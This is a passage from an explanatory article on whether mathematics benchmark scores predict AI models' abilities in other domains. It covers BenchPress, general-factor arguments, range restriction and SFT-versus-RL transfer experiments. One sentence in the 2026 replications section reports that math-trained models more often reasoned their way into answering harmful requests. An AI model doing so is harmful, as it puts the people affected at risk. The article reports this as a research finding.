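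It also beat simple baselines on two independent collections of scores. On one built from HELM, its median error was 2.9 points, against 4.1 for using each benchmark's median. On a much larger collection called Every Eval Ever, the median errors were 2.9 and 7.0.

Some predictions are off by much more than the median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated that a range around each prediction would have to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. That is precise enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but often too imprecise to choose between two leading models.

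### The five probes

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a probe set one benchmark at a time, each time adding the one that reduced the overall error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). With a model's scores on these five, BenchPress had a median error of 3.93 points. With a second set, chosen from 25 cheaper benchmarks, the median error was 4.55 points. That set also included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, along with Aider Polyglot (code editing) and two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME 2026.

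When they extended the sets to ten benchmarks, the choices leaned heavily toward reasoning and mathematics. Their explanation is that reasoning accounts for much of the variation in the matrix, so these tests best predict a model's other scores. Both sets of five span more than one domain and include GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which contain biology questions, so this result does not by itself support a mathematics-only suite.

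The figure of 3.93 also understates BenchPress's prediction error, because it covers the whole scorecard and counts the five probe scores as predictions with zero error. If all 84 models had taken all five probes, 420 of the 2,604 scores would be exact for this reason. The overall median would then be at about the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores BenchPress had to predict, so the median error on those scores would be higher. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the probes using the same matrix on which they measured the error, and they caution that the result does not estimate how well this fixed set would work on new data.

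They ran a more realistic test on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on earlier models, gave it a few randomly chosen scores from the new model and used it to predict the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

Here too, revealed scores count as having zero error, which makes a large difference for models with few scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the matrix. Revealing ten of them sets ten of the 21 errors to zero, so the median is the smallest of the remaining eleven, and the reported error is 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so ten revealed scores distort its median much less, and its reported error is 5.7 points.

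Chosen probes clearly outperformed random ones at every size, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than their number. This seems to contradict Spearman's principle of the indifference of the indicator, but the comparison partly measures how widely each benchmark is reported. A model's score on a probe is available only if someone has published it. With 23.3% of the cells filled, five random benchmarks give only about 1.2 scores per model on average, while five widely reported ones give many more. A fair test of Spearman's principle would compare sets of probes for which every model has a score.

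### Removing a benchmark's own category

Even if scores in different subjects are highly correlated, BenchPress might predict a mathematics score well only because its training data include other mathematics scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by removing all other benchmarks in the same category as the one being predicted from the training data and measuring the error again. They did this for 43 benchmarks, with ten random repetitions.

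They found no reliable change. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the removal had no effect, and they treated values below 0.01 as evidence of an effect. The *p*-values were 0.832 for percentage error and 0.725 for error in points. When they instead removed every benchmark that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target, whatever its subject, the errors changed reliably (*p* < 0.001). BenchPress evidently relies on benchmarks that rank models similarly to the target, and these often come from other subjects.

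This is the most direct evidence that a suite can predict results in a domain it doesn't include. It doesn't prove that removing a category does no harm, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a high *p*-value can also mean there was too little data to detect an effect. BenchPress also had many more scores to predict from than five probes would provide. Models in the matrix have an average of 31 scores, and about half of those scores were visible before the category was removed.

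The categories also overlap. MathVista, which poses mathematics problems with images, is in the mathematics category, but its closest match in the matrix, with a correlation of 0.99, is MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions with images in the multimodal category. Terminal-Bench, a family of tests in which models work at a computer's command line, has versions in both the coding category and the agentic category, which covers tasks that require a model to take a series of actions by itself. Removing one category can therefore leave benchmarks that closely resemble the target.

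Some of the correlations between benchmarks in different subjects are probably coincidences. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and WideSearch, a benchmark of web research, also have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this doesn't mean one kind of performance predicts the other. All five were leading models, and with so few of them, almost any two benchmarks will correlate.

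### Coverage of biology in the BenchPress matrix

The evidence from BenchPress is strongest for the kinds of test that developers report most. More than half of its 133 benchmarks test agentic tasks and tool use (26), mathematics (23) or coding (21). Most of the known scores come from these three groups and from tests of general knowledge. The median error over the whole matrix can therefore be low even when predictions are poor for a subject with only a few benchmarks.

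The science category has four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a larger version of GPQA, SuperGPQA and CritPt. None is devoted to biology. GPQA covers biology alongside physics and chemistry, but you can't tell from a model's total score how it did on the biology questions. GPQA Diamond is also the first probe in both sets of five, so in those experiments BenchPress is given its score instead of predicting it.

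The nearest other test is HealthBench, which grades answers in conversations about health. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the other benchmark that best matched it, and HealthBench had one of the five weakest matches. Its best match was GraphWalks, a test of tracing connections through a very long text, with a correlation of −0.79. Models that did better on GraphWalks tended to do worse on HealthBench, but this is more likely an accident of which models were tested on both than a real trade-off. A simple regression on GraphWalks alone still predicted HealthBench scores with a median error of only 2.75 points, probably because those scores were close together. BenchPress, which uses all of a model's known scores, may do better or worse.

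Zeng and Papailiopoulos list scientific simulators, robotics and audio among the areas where they have not tested BenchPress. They also say it cannot reliably predict a model whose pattern of strengths has no close counterpart in the matrix. A model with special training in laboratory biology could easily be such a case, and the matrix would have no biology column to show the difference.

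## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Mathematics and biology scores might rise together because one ability produces both. In that case, a mathematics score should still indicate how well a model would do in biology, even if its developer trained it in a new way. But if the scores rise together only because developers work on every subject at once, a mathematics score could stop being a reliable substitute for a biology score if a developer focused on fewer subjects.

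### Deep and contingent explanations

Greg Burnham described two possible explanations in his analysis for Epoch AI. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each one. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

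Burnham sees precedents for both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text but beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

It is hard to tell the two worlds apart from a table of scores. Suppose developers A, B and C each divide their spending equally among mathematics, coding and biology, while D spends everything on mathematics. In the contingent world, each unit of spending adds 10 points in the subject it is spent on. In the deep world, it adds a third as many points in all three subjects.

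| Developer | Spending (mathematics, coding, biology) | Scores in the contingent world | Scores in the deep world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 30, 30 |
| D | 9, 0, 0 | 90, 0, 0 | 30, 30, 30 |

Without developer D, scores are identical in the two worlds, and mathematics scores predict biology scores perfectly in both. An analyst who used D's mathematics score to predict its biology score would be right in the deep world, but in the contingent world would predict 90 for a model that scores 0. In the contingent world, a mathematics-only suite can therefore substitute for tests of other subjects only while developers keep their spending in proportion, and an analyst can't tell from a mathematics score when a developer has stopped doing so.

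The real world could lie anywhere between these extremes. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats both explanations as open. It also suggests a candidate for the deep factor, the length of context over which a model can keep reasoning coherently. The close relationship, mentioned earlier, between METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index is another clue to what the factor might be.

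### Second components

Burnham's second component has a recognisable pattern, whereas only noise would remain after the first component if a single underlying ability explained everything the scores have in common. Its largest positive weights are on The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33), which all require a model to carry out a series of actions. Its largest negative weights are on VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), which test vision, and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model with a high value on this component tends to be better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general level.

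Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. His explanation is that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and did not invest similarly in advanced mathematics, so its models did not become exceptional at it. If coding and mathematics depended on a single ability, work on one should have improved the other just as much.

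Burnham calls this "not very strong evidence" for the contingent world. The component barely stood out from noise, and the estimates he used to fill gaps in the data may have exaggerated it. His estimates of a Claude model's missing scores may often have relied on other Claude models' scores, which would make the family look more uniform than it is.

He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, might be stronger evidence. Developers would have less reason to buy such data if improvement in one area carried over to all the others. But he notes that they might buy it even if the training generalises very well.

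The BenchPress matrix also has a second factor, which divides benchmarks by domain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the matrix using two factors. All 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign and similar size on the first factor. The second separated coding and long-text tests from competition mathematics and web research. The second factor did not order models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked above the much newer GPT-5.5.

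Four of the five models at the top of this factor were Claude models, and GPT-5.4 was among the five at the bottom. Both studies therefore place Claude models opposite hard mathematics. They differ on agentic tasks, which are on Claude's side in Burnham's analysis, while BenchPress places web research on the other side. "Agentic" is evidently too broad to count as one domain, since operating a computer and searching the web may require different preparation.

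The age of the benchmarks may explain part of the BenchPress result. The coding end includes MBPP+, which extends a benchmark from 2021, and the opposite end includes two mathematics contests from 2026. Few models are likely to have been tested on both kinds, so the contrast may depend heavily on estimated scores. GPT-5.4 also has little in common with the other four models at the bottom, which were small ones such as Gemma 3 1B.

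Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite work by Zhang and colleagues that relates the second component to "task preparation", meaning how much a model was trained on the kind of task in the benchmark. That would fit the contingent explanation. However, the first component is much larger than the second, and it would look the same under either explanation.

### Release date and model size

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have spent more years reading. Release date can make benchmark scores correlate in a similar way. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2022 on almost any test, so even two unrelated benchmarks will rank models in much the same order if the models were released years apart. The worked model above would be the same if *G* stood for release date instead of ability.

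Size has a similar effect, and most studies of the general factor mix models of very different sizes. The 29 models that Burnell and colleagues studied had between 410 million and 530 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the BenchPress matrix, the known sizes range from 1 billion to 1.6 trillion. On its first component, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score highest and Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and GPT-3.5 Turbo score lowest, but almost any test would separate these two groups.

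Kearns tried to measure how much of the general factor reflects model size. He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning puzzles. The tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. He then fitted an S-shaped curve predicting each task's score from the logarithm of the parameter count, and correlated the parts of the scores that the curves didn't explain. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

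In the worked model, the correlation would fall from 0.64 to 0.48 if the general factor lost about half its variance. This matches another of Kearns's results, in which size explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor of a standard factor model. Size therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the factor in his data.

Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory, a stand-in for model size. In the standard statistical model, that factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. His own statistical model includes the size of the language models and adjusts scores for guessing and for the limits at 0% and 100%. It produced three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

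But a version that used the adjusted scores and left out size gave almost the same result, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the adjustment, rather than the inclusion of size, split the dominant factor. All three factors in Kearns's model also rise with size, so they probably correlate, and there could still be a general factor above them.

Including size did give a better balance between fit and simplicity on two standard measures. Kearns's model also had a lower average squared error than a principal-components method when predicting scores on omitted tasks (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). All the tasks were multiple-choice questions from one collection, so the results may not apply to agentic or laboratory tasks.

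Whether to remove the effect of size at all is also debatable. If making a model larger improves it at everything, the deep explanation could be true partly because of size, and removing the effect of size would remove part of what the analyst wants to measure. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data, and the remaining correlation of 0.48 could still include effects of data and release date. The adjusted figure is most useful for comparing models of similar size.

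### Comparing models of similar strength

Customers usually choose among a few strong models and care little about how these compare with a model from 2022. Correlations between benchmark scores fall when the comparison includes only models of similar overall strength, an effect called range restriction, and this makes a narrow suite much less useful to these customers.

In the worked model, the general factor *G* contributes 0.64 to the variance of each score and the domain-specific component contributes 0.36. If an analyst keeps only models with similar values of *G*, so that its variance falls to a quarter, the general factor contributes 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, while the domain-specific component still contributes 0.36. The correlation between two domains is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31. A mathematics score therefore explains only about 9% of the variance in biology scores within the restricted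 group, compared with 41% among all the models.

| Variance of *G* | Correlation between two domains | Share of biology variance explained by mathematics | Pairs in 100 where the better model at mathematics is worse at biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 41% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 22% | 34 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 9% | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 2% | 45 |

A varied suite also explains much less when the models differ less. Scores in five domains other than biology explain 58% of the variance in biology scores among all models, but 21% in the group with a quarter of the variance. If every model has an ability, as in the ADeLe paper's example, there is no variance left to explain.

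Among all models, knowing the mathematics score reduces the typical error in predicting a biology score from 10 points to 7.7. In the restricted group, biology scores have a standard deviation of only 7.2 points, and knowing the mathematics score reduces the error to 6.9. So a method can have similar errors in both groups even though, in the restricted group, it is barely better than guessing the average. A median error like the one reported for BenchPress should therefore be compared with the spread of the models' scores.

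Noise also matters more when models are similar. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that different testing software can shift a score by more than 5. These shifts matter little between models 40 points apart, but they can reverse the order of two leading models. Correlations among similar models would therefore fall even if the deep explanation were entirely correct, so a low correlation would not prove the contingent explanation.

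Correlations computed only among recent leading models would show how much a narrow suite helps with such choices. But there are few of these models, and they often lack scores on the same tests. GDPval and WideSearch, for example, had only five models in common. Even ten models would be too few to distinguish between the first and third rows of the table, because an observed correlation of 0.31 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.79, which includes 0.64.

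### Question formats and the choice of benchmarks

Scores can also rise together because the tests are alike. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 benchmarks using 32 models and found high correlations between scores on almost all of them. The correlations were highest within the same benchmark family or question format. In MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, history scores correlated more strongly with chemistry scores than with scores on a history benchmark from outside the collection.

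Scores on a multiple-choice mathematics test may predict scores on a multiple-choice biology test partly because both are multiple-choice. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the final stages of training and contamination (test questions appearing in a model's training data). A model trained on one part of a benchmark family may well have been trained on the others.

They devised another measure of overlap, based on perplexity, to avoid the effect of format. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the next word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity of that word is 20. Low perplexity suggests that the model was trained on similar text.

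For each benchmark, Wu and colleagues searched a large open collection of text for words whose perplexity correlated with scores on that benchmark across the 32 models. They kept roughly the 1% with the strongest correlations, then added these words to a regression one at a time until another word no longer improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. They call the selected words, with the text before them, the benchmark's signature. Two benchmarks overlap on this measure if the models with high perplexity on one signature also have high perplexity on the other.

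Benchmarks that test the same function, such as two logic tests, had an average overlap of 0.285, compared with 0.105 for benchmarks that test different functions. The overlap between mathematics and logic was 0.21. Coding was the most isolated function, with only a moderate link to tests of noticing missing information. Question format and benchmark family had almost no effect on the signatures.

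These results suggest that models differ by domain in ways that ordinary score correlations hide, which gives some support to the contingent explanation. But an overlap of 0.285 is low for two benchmarks meant to test the same thing. A search through billions of words with only 32 models can pick up chance patterns, although Wu and colleagues report that their method also worked on models left out of the search. Such noise would lower every overlap, so the contrast between 0.285 and 0.105 is more informative than either number alone. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that overlap between functions could mean either that the abilities really depend on each other or that the benchmarks test skills outside their stated subject.

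The choice of benchmarks also affects whether scores rise together. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark designers, deliberately or not, favour tests that separate current and near-future leading models. New benchmarks in 2024 concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release models trained for such reasoning. If many new tests reward the same strengths, a general index gives those strengths more weight, and models that have them appear to improve broadly.

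As evidence, Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones in Epoch AI's index, though he calls his account far from conclusive. He also suggests that a general factor appears among language models because they are built in similar ways, as human brains are. He expects the common factor would be much weaker if models took human IQ tests or people took AI benchmarks. On this account, a general factor could be real for today's language models but not apply to a system built differently.

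### A test with an unusual benchmark

Burnham proposed telling the two worlds apart by finding an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual task and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. They should correlate in the deep world, even if no developer has worked on the task, but not in the contingent world.

He sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what leading models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for those models. He also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a collection of well-known unusual tests would contain too many on which general capability seems to make no difference.

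Epoch AI describes two results that come close to this test. Models have improved on its puzzles from a game it has not named, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. MirrorCode asks models to write large software packages from scratch, and they do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones.

Both results count against an extreme contingent world, in which models would not improve at abilities that nobody paid to develop. But the puzzles may draw on skills that models learned from chess or other games, and tasks in a rare programming language still require programming skills. Epoch AI gives no correlation between either result and general capability. It says the extent of generalisation is less clear for tasks further from the training data, including those whose answers are hard to check.

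Scores on the visual pattern puzzles mentioned earlier are evidence against this, since they were almost unrelated to scores on standard benchmarks. But the sample was small, and a model may do poorly on visual puzzles for reasons other than weak reasoning.

Epoch AI also asks whether leading developers are equally far ahead in every domain. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may concentrate their smaller budgets on central areas such as coding and neglect less prominent ones. In the contingent world, their models would then lag furthest in the neglected areas. Researchers could test this without knowing exactly what the models were trained on, but they would need benchmarks in those areas.

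## What a mathematics-only suite misses

Researchers often use mathematics as a stand-in for reasoning in general, largely because mathematics tests are easy to mark. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problems are clear, the solutions are unambiguous, and the answer is often a single number or expression that a program can check. These properties also make mathematics easy to train on. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the few subjects in which developers can produce long worked solutions in bulk and verify them.

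A mathematics-only suite is convenient, but it leaves out many abilities. A contest problem states nearly everything the solver needs, so it tests little factual knowledge outside mathematics. Only the final answer counts, so a model usually loses no points for ignoring a word limit or a required layout. Most problems consist of text and end after one response, so they don't test vision or long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Because every problem has a right answer, the suite also doesn't test judgments such as which of two grant proposals is better argued.

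A mathematics score might still predict performance on such tasks, since mathematics benchmarks are among the better predictors in existing score matrices. But those matrices cover models whose developers worked on many subjects at once. Training a model only on mathematics and then testing it on everything else comes close to reproducing the case of developer D in the invented spending table, the only case that distinguished the deep world from the contingent world.

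### Two models trained on the same problems

Huan and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. They collected about 47,000 mathematics problems and trained copies of the model on them, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for some and reinforcement learning (RL) for others. In SFT, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote these solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. In RL, the model writes its own attempts, in this case 16 per problem, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

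| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | Contest mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
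| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a text | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the one-point gap between the two trained models is less than a third of a problem. On IFEval the gap is 27.7 points. A developer who looked only at AIME 2025 would have had no reason to prefer either model, although only one had become much worse at following instructions. The SFT model trails by 8.8 points on OlympiadBench, which would have been a hint, but nobody could tell from that result that the model had also become worse at programming and at answering questions about a text.

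In one example of such a failure, Huan and colleagues asked both models for a resignation email, with the instruction to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The RL model did so. The SFT model began by deliberating about the request, went over the same points for more than 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and never wrote the email.

The scoring method may explain part of the IFEval gap. In the same paper, the finished assistant version of Qwen3-14B scores 90.5 on IFEval with its "thinking" mode off and 42.9 with it on. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports 82.7 and 82.1 for the same model, with the thinking text removed before scoring. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also shows no penalty for thinking in the smaller Qwen3-8B. Huan and colleagues may therefore have scored the thinking text as part of the answer, which would make the answer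 violate many instructions about length and format.

This can't easily explain everything, because a third copy, trained on solutions without thinking text, scored 41.4. The HaluEval result is similarly ambiguous. A model that guessed whether a passage contained invented content should be right about half the time, so a score of 2.3 probably means the scoring program rarely found an answer in the expected form. Failing to answer in that form is a real defect for anyone who needs usable output, but it is different from losing the ability to recognise invented content.

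Huan and colleagues also measured how much training had changed the models' next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On IFEval requests, it was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the copy trained on solutions without thinking text. Imitating mathematics solutions had changed how that copy wrote even on requests unrelated to mathematics.

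The RL model is good evidence for the opposing view. It trained only on mathematics, yet improved on all eight benchmarks outside mathematics, including by 10.9 points on programming and 15.1 on graduate-level science. That would not happen in an extreme contingent world. But the gains were very uneven. Its AIME 2025 score quadrupled while its IFEval score rose by 0.8 points, so even here the mathematics score does little to predict the size of the improvement elsewhere.

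### The Transferability Index

To compare models that started from different levels, Huan and colleagues devised the Transferability Index. (Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another.) For each benchmark they calculate a relative gain:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

They average these gains within three groups, mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning, which correspond to the first, second and last four rows of the table. The index for a group is then

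Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The RL model's average relative gain was 1.76 in mathematics and 0.52 in the non-reasoning group, which gives an index of 29. The SFT model gained 1.57 in mathematics and lost 0.65 in the non-reasoning group, for an index of −41. A positive index means scores outside mathematics rose on average.

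Dividing by the starting score gives very heavy weight to any benchmark on which the model started badly. The RL model's rise from 10.7 to 65.4 on ACPBench is a relative gain of 5.1, which makes up 87% of its total for other reasoning. Huan and colleagues report an index for this group of 68.6 for SFT and 79.6 for RL, but recalculating it from their scores gives about 86 and 84, which reverses the order. Without ACPBench, the values would be just below zero for SFT and about 15 for RL.

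The second division, by the gain in mathematics, also makes the index misleading. The copy that learned from solutions without thinking text lost less in the non-reasoning group than the other SFT model, 0.45 against 0.65, but its index is −250 because it gained so little in mathematics. Individual benchmark scores are a safer guide than any of these summaries. Even the plain average needs checking, since the paper lists the RL model's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.

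Huan and colleagues also evaluated more than 20 openly available models that other teams had trained for reasoning. In their table of index values, all nine SFT models had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models had a positive one (the exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, at −6.8). For other reasoning tasks, though, eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index. The paper's claim that most models strong in mathematics fail to transfer their gains therefore holds much better for conversation and instruction following than for science or planning.

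The models' different starting points confound this comparison. All six RL models began as base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models began as finished assistants, which had more ability to lose. Before any reasoning training, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.4 on IFEval and the assistant version scored 80.0. The controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B is more convincing because all its copies had the same starting point.

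### Short and long solutions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared several ways of teaching mathematics to models and tested the models on reasoning and programming, but not on instruction following. The length of the worked solutions mattered a great deal. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on general conversations, with and without a set of short mathematics solutions. Adding these solutions raised its GSM8K score from 40.7 to 72.4 but lowered its scores on six of eight general reasoning benchmarks.

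They also tested LIMO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that another team had trained on just 817 mathematics problems with long solutions, in which the writer checks and revises each step. LIMO beat the original model on all six non-mathematics benchmarks in the comparison. Its score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose from 26.4 to 44.5, while its GSM8K score slipped from 95.9 to 94.5. Someone who relied on GSM8K would have missed these gains, just as they would have missed the losses on other benchmarks that came with the large GSM8K gain in the first case.

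Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute LIMO's improvement to a tendency to reason at length that carried over to other subjects. On the logic benchmark LogiQA, the model's average response grew from about 414 tokens to 2,303.

Their RL results include another pair of models that a mathematics suite would barely separate, though they differ widely on other benchmarks. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, but one had supervised fine-tuning first. The fine-tuned model scored 85.1 on MATH, against 81.5 for the other. It also scored 16.7 points higher on GPQA Diamond, but 16.5 points lower on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

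### Replications in 2026

Two studies from 2026 repeated parts of the Qwen3-14B experiment, and both complicate the contrast between SFT and RL. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier researchers had stopped SFT too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long mathematics solutions. As in earlier studies, one pass through the data produced large gains in mathematics and weak or negative results on some other tests. When they continued for eight passes, most scores that had fallen recovered. IFEval ended at 68.9, above its starting value of 64.2, and GPQA Diamond rose from 44.1 to 63.3.

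Not every model recovered. InternLM2.5-20B, another base model, still scored lower on IFEval after eight passes (46.9) than before training (51.1). Smaller models also gained little outside mathematics. Safety declined even as reasoning improved, which mathematics problems would not reveal. The trained models more often used their reasoning to justify answering harmful requests, for instance by arguing that the answer would serve an educational purpose.

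Ren and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on the same solutions with the thinking text removed. This copy scored 17.0 on AIME 2024, against 66.0 for the copy trained on the full text, but it was slightly better at following instructions, scoring 71.7 against 68.9 on IFEval. A mathematics-only suite would have shown the large gap in mathematics but not that the two models were about equally good at following instructions.

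In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the mathematics data from Huan and colleagues and added a second starting model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. They tested each model on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Starting model and training | AIME 2025, before and after | IFEval, before and after | Other benchmarks that improved, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
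| Qwen3-14B, SFT | 14.0, 48.7 | 66.2, 22.0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B, RL | 14.0, 25.2 | 66.2, 59.6 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, SFT | 17.4, 23.9 | 69.3, 23.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, RL | 17.4, 21.8 | 69.3, 68.1 | 4 |

The central finding also holds for the two Gemma models, which have similar mathematics scores but differ by 44 points on IFEval. The Qwen model that was far ahead in mathematics was far behind on IFEval, although it was also 8.8 points ahead on GPQA Diamond. The SFT models scored zero on two benchmarks, so unusable answer formats probably account for some of their losses here too.

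RL did worse in the new study than in the original experiment. It lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 6.6 points and Gemma's scores on 10 of the 14 benchmarks. On a test of tool use, RL on the same problems lowered Qwen's score by 8.2 points and raised Gemma's by 9.3. Cheng and colleagues also found that the untrained Qwen model scored 54.3 on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, where Huan and colleagues had measured 10.7. RL raised the score by 11.8 points in the new study and 54.7 in the earlier one, so the earlier gain may have come mostly from learning to give answers in the expected form.

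### What carries over from mathematics

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with a theory in which a model first picks an approach to a problem and then carries it out. In this theory, RL on mathematics makes the model more likely to pick the approaches that solve the training problems, and this change carries over to other tasks that the model represents similarly.

Suppose that before mathematics training, a model would choose approach A 50% of the time on some new task, B 30% and C 20%, and that the training favours A and B. In the theory's limiting case, the model stops choosing C and keeps A and B in their old proportions. The chance of choosing an approach that works then rises from 30% to 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5% if only B works on the new task, but falls from 20% to zero if only C works. The same training can therefore help with one task and cause failure on another, and the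 mathematics score would be the same in both cases.

According to this theory, SFT carries a greater risk than RL because it favours only the approaches in the demonstrations, while RL favours every approach that gets the right answer. The theory rests on strong simplifying assumptions, but Cheng and colleagues did find this kind of narrowing. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after.

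Other experiments suggest that training carries over to new problems more through a shared method of solution than through a shared subject. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its GPQA Diamond score rose by 8.9 points and its programming score by 6.3, though the game contains no science or code. Within mathematics, *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compared training on examples that shared the target problems' topic with training on examples that shared their reasoning approach. The shared approach gave better results in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points in one design and 14.3 in the other.

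If this is right, mathematics scores should be most informative about tasks that reward long, careful deduction, and least informative about tasks that depend on stored facts or on doing exactly what a user asked. The boundary is not sharp, since *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found no useful transfer between mathematics and programming in either direction, even though both reward careful deduction. However, some of its models had no general language training first, so they may have had little shared ability for the new skills to build on. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that RL on mathematics preserved other skills better than SFT did, but improved them only a little.

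### Two leading models in September 2026

The models in these experiments are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Outsiders can't repeat the training of the commercial models, so they have to rely on published scores, which show a milder version of the same problem.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents FrontierMath Tier 4 as saturated, with the model scoring 98%. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, gives the score as 97.6% in its summary of the launch results, against 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Astra scored 57.2%, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and two older Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5. A buyer who judged by Tier 4 would pick Astra over Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 is better at answering expert questions across many fields.

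This is only one reversal, and Astra also led on two science benchmarks. It scored 64.6% against 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and had the highest published score on GPQA Diamond. Humanity's Last Exam includes mathematics questions, so its total doesn't show in which subjects Astra fell behind. The Tier 4 lead is also uncertain, because it amounts to about four problems in a set of about 40, and because OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

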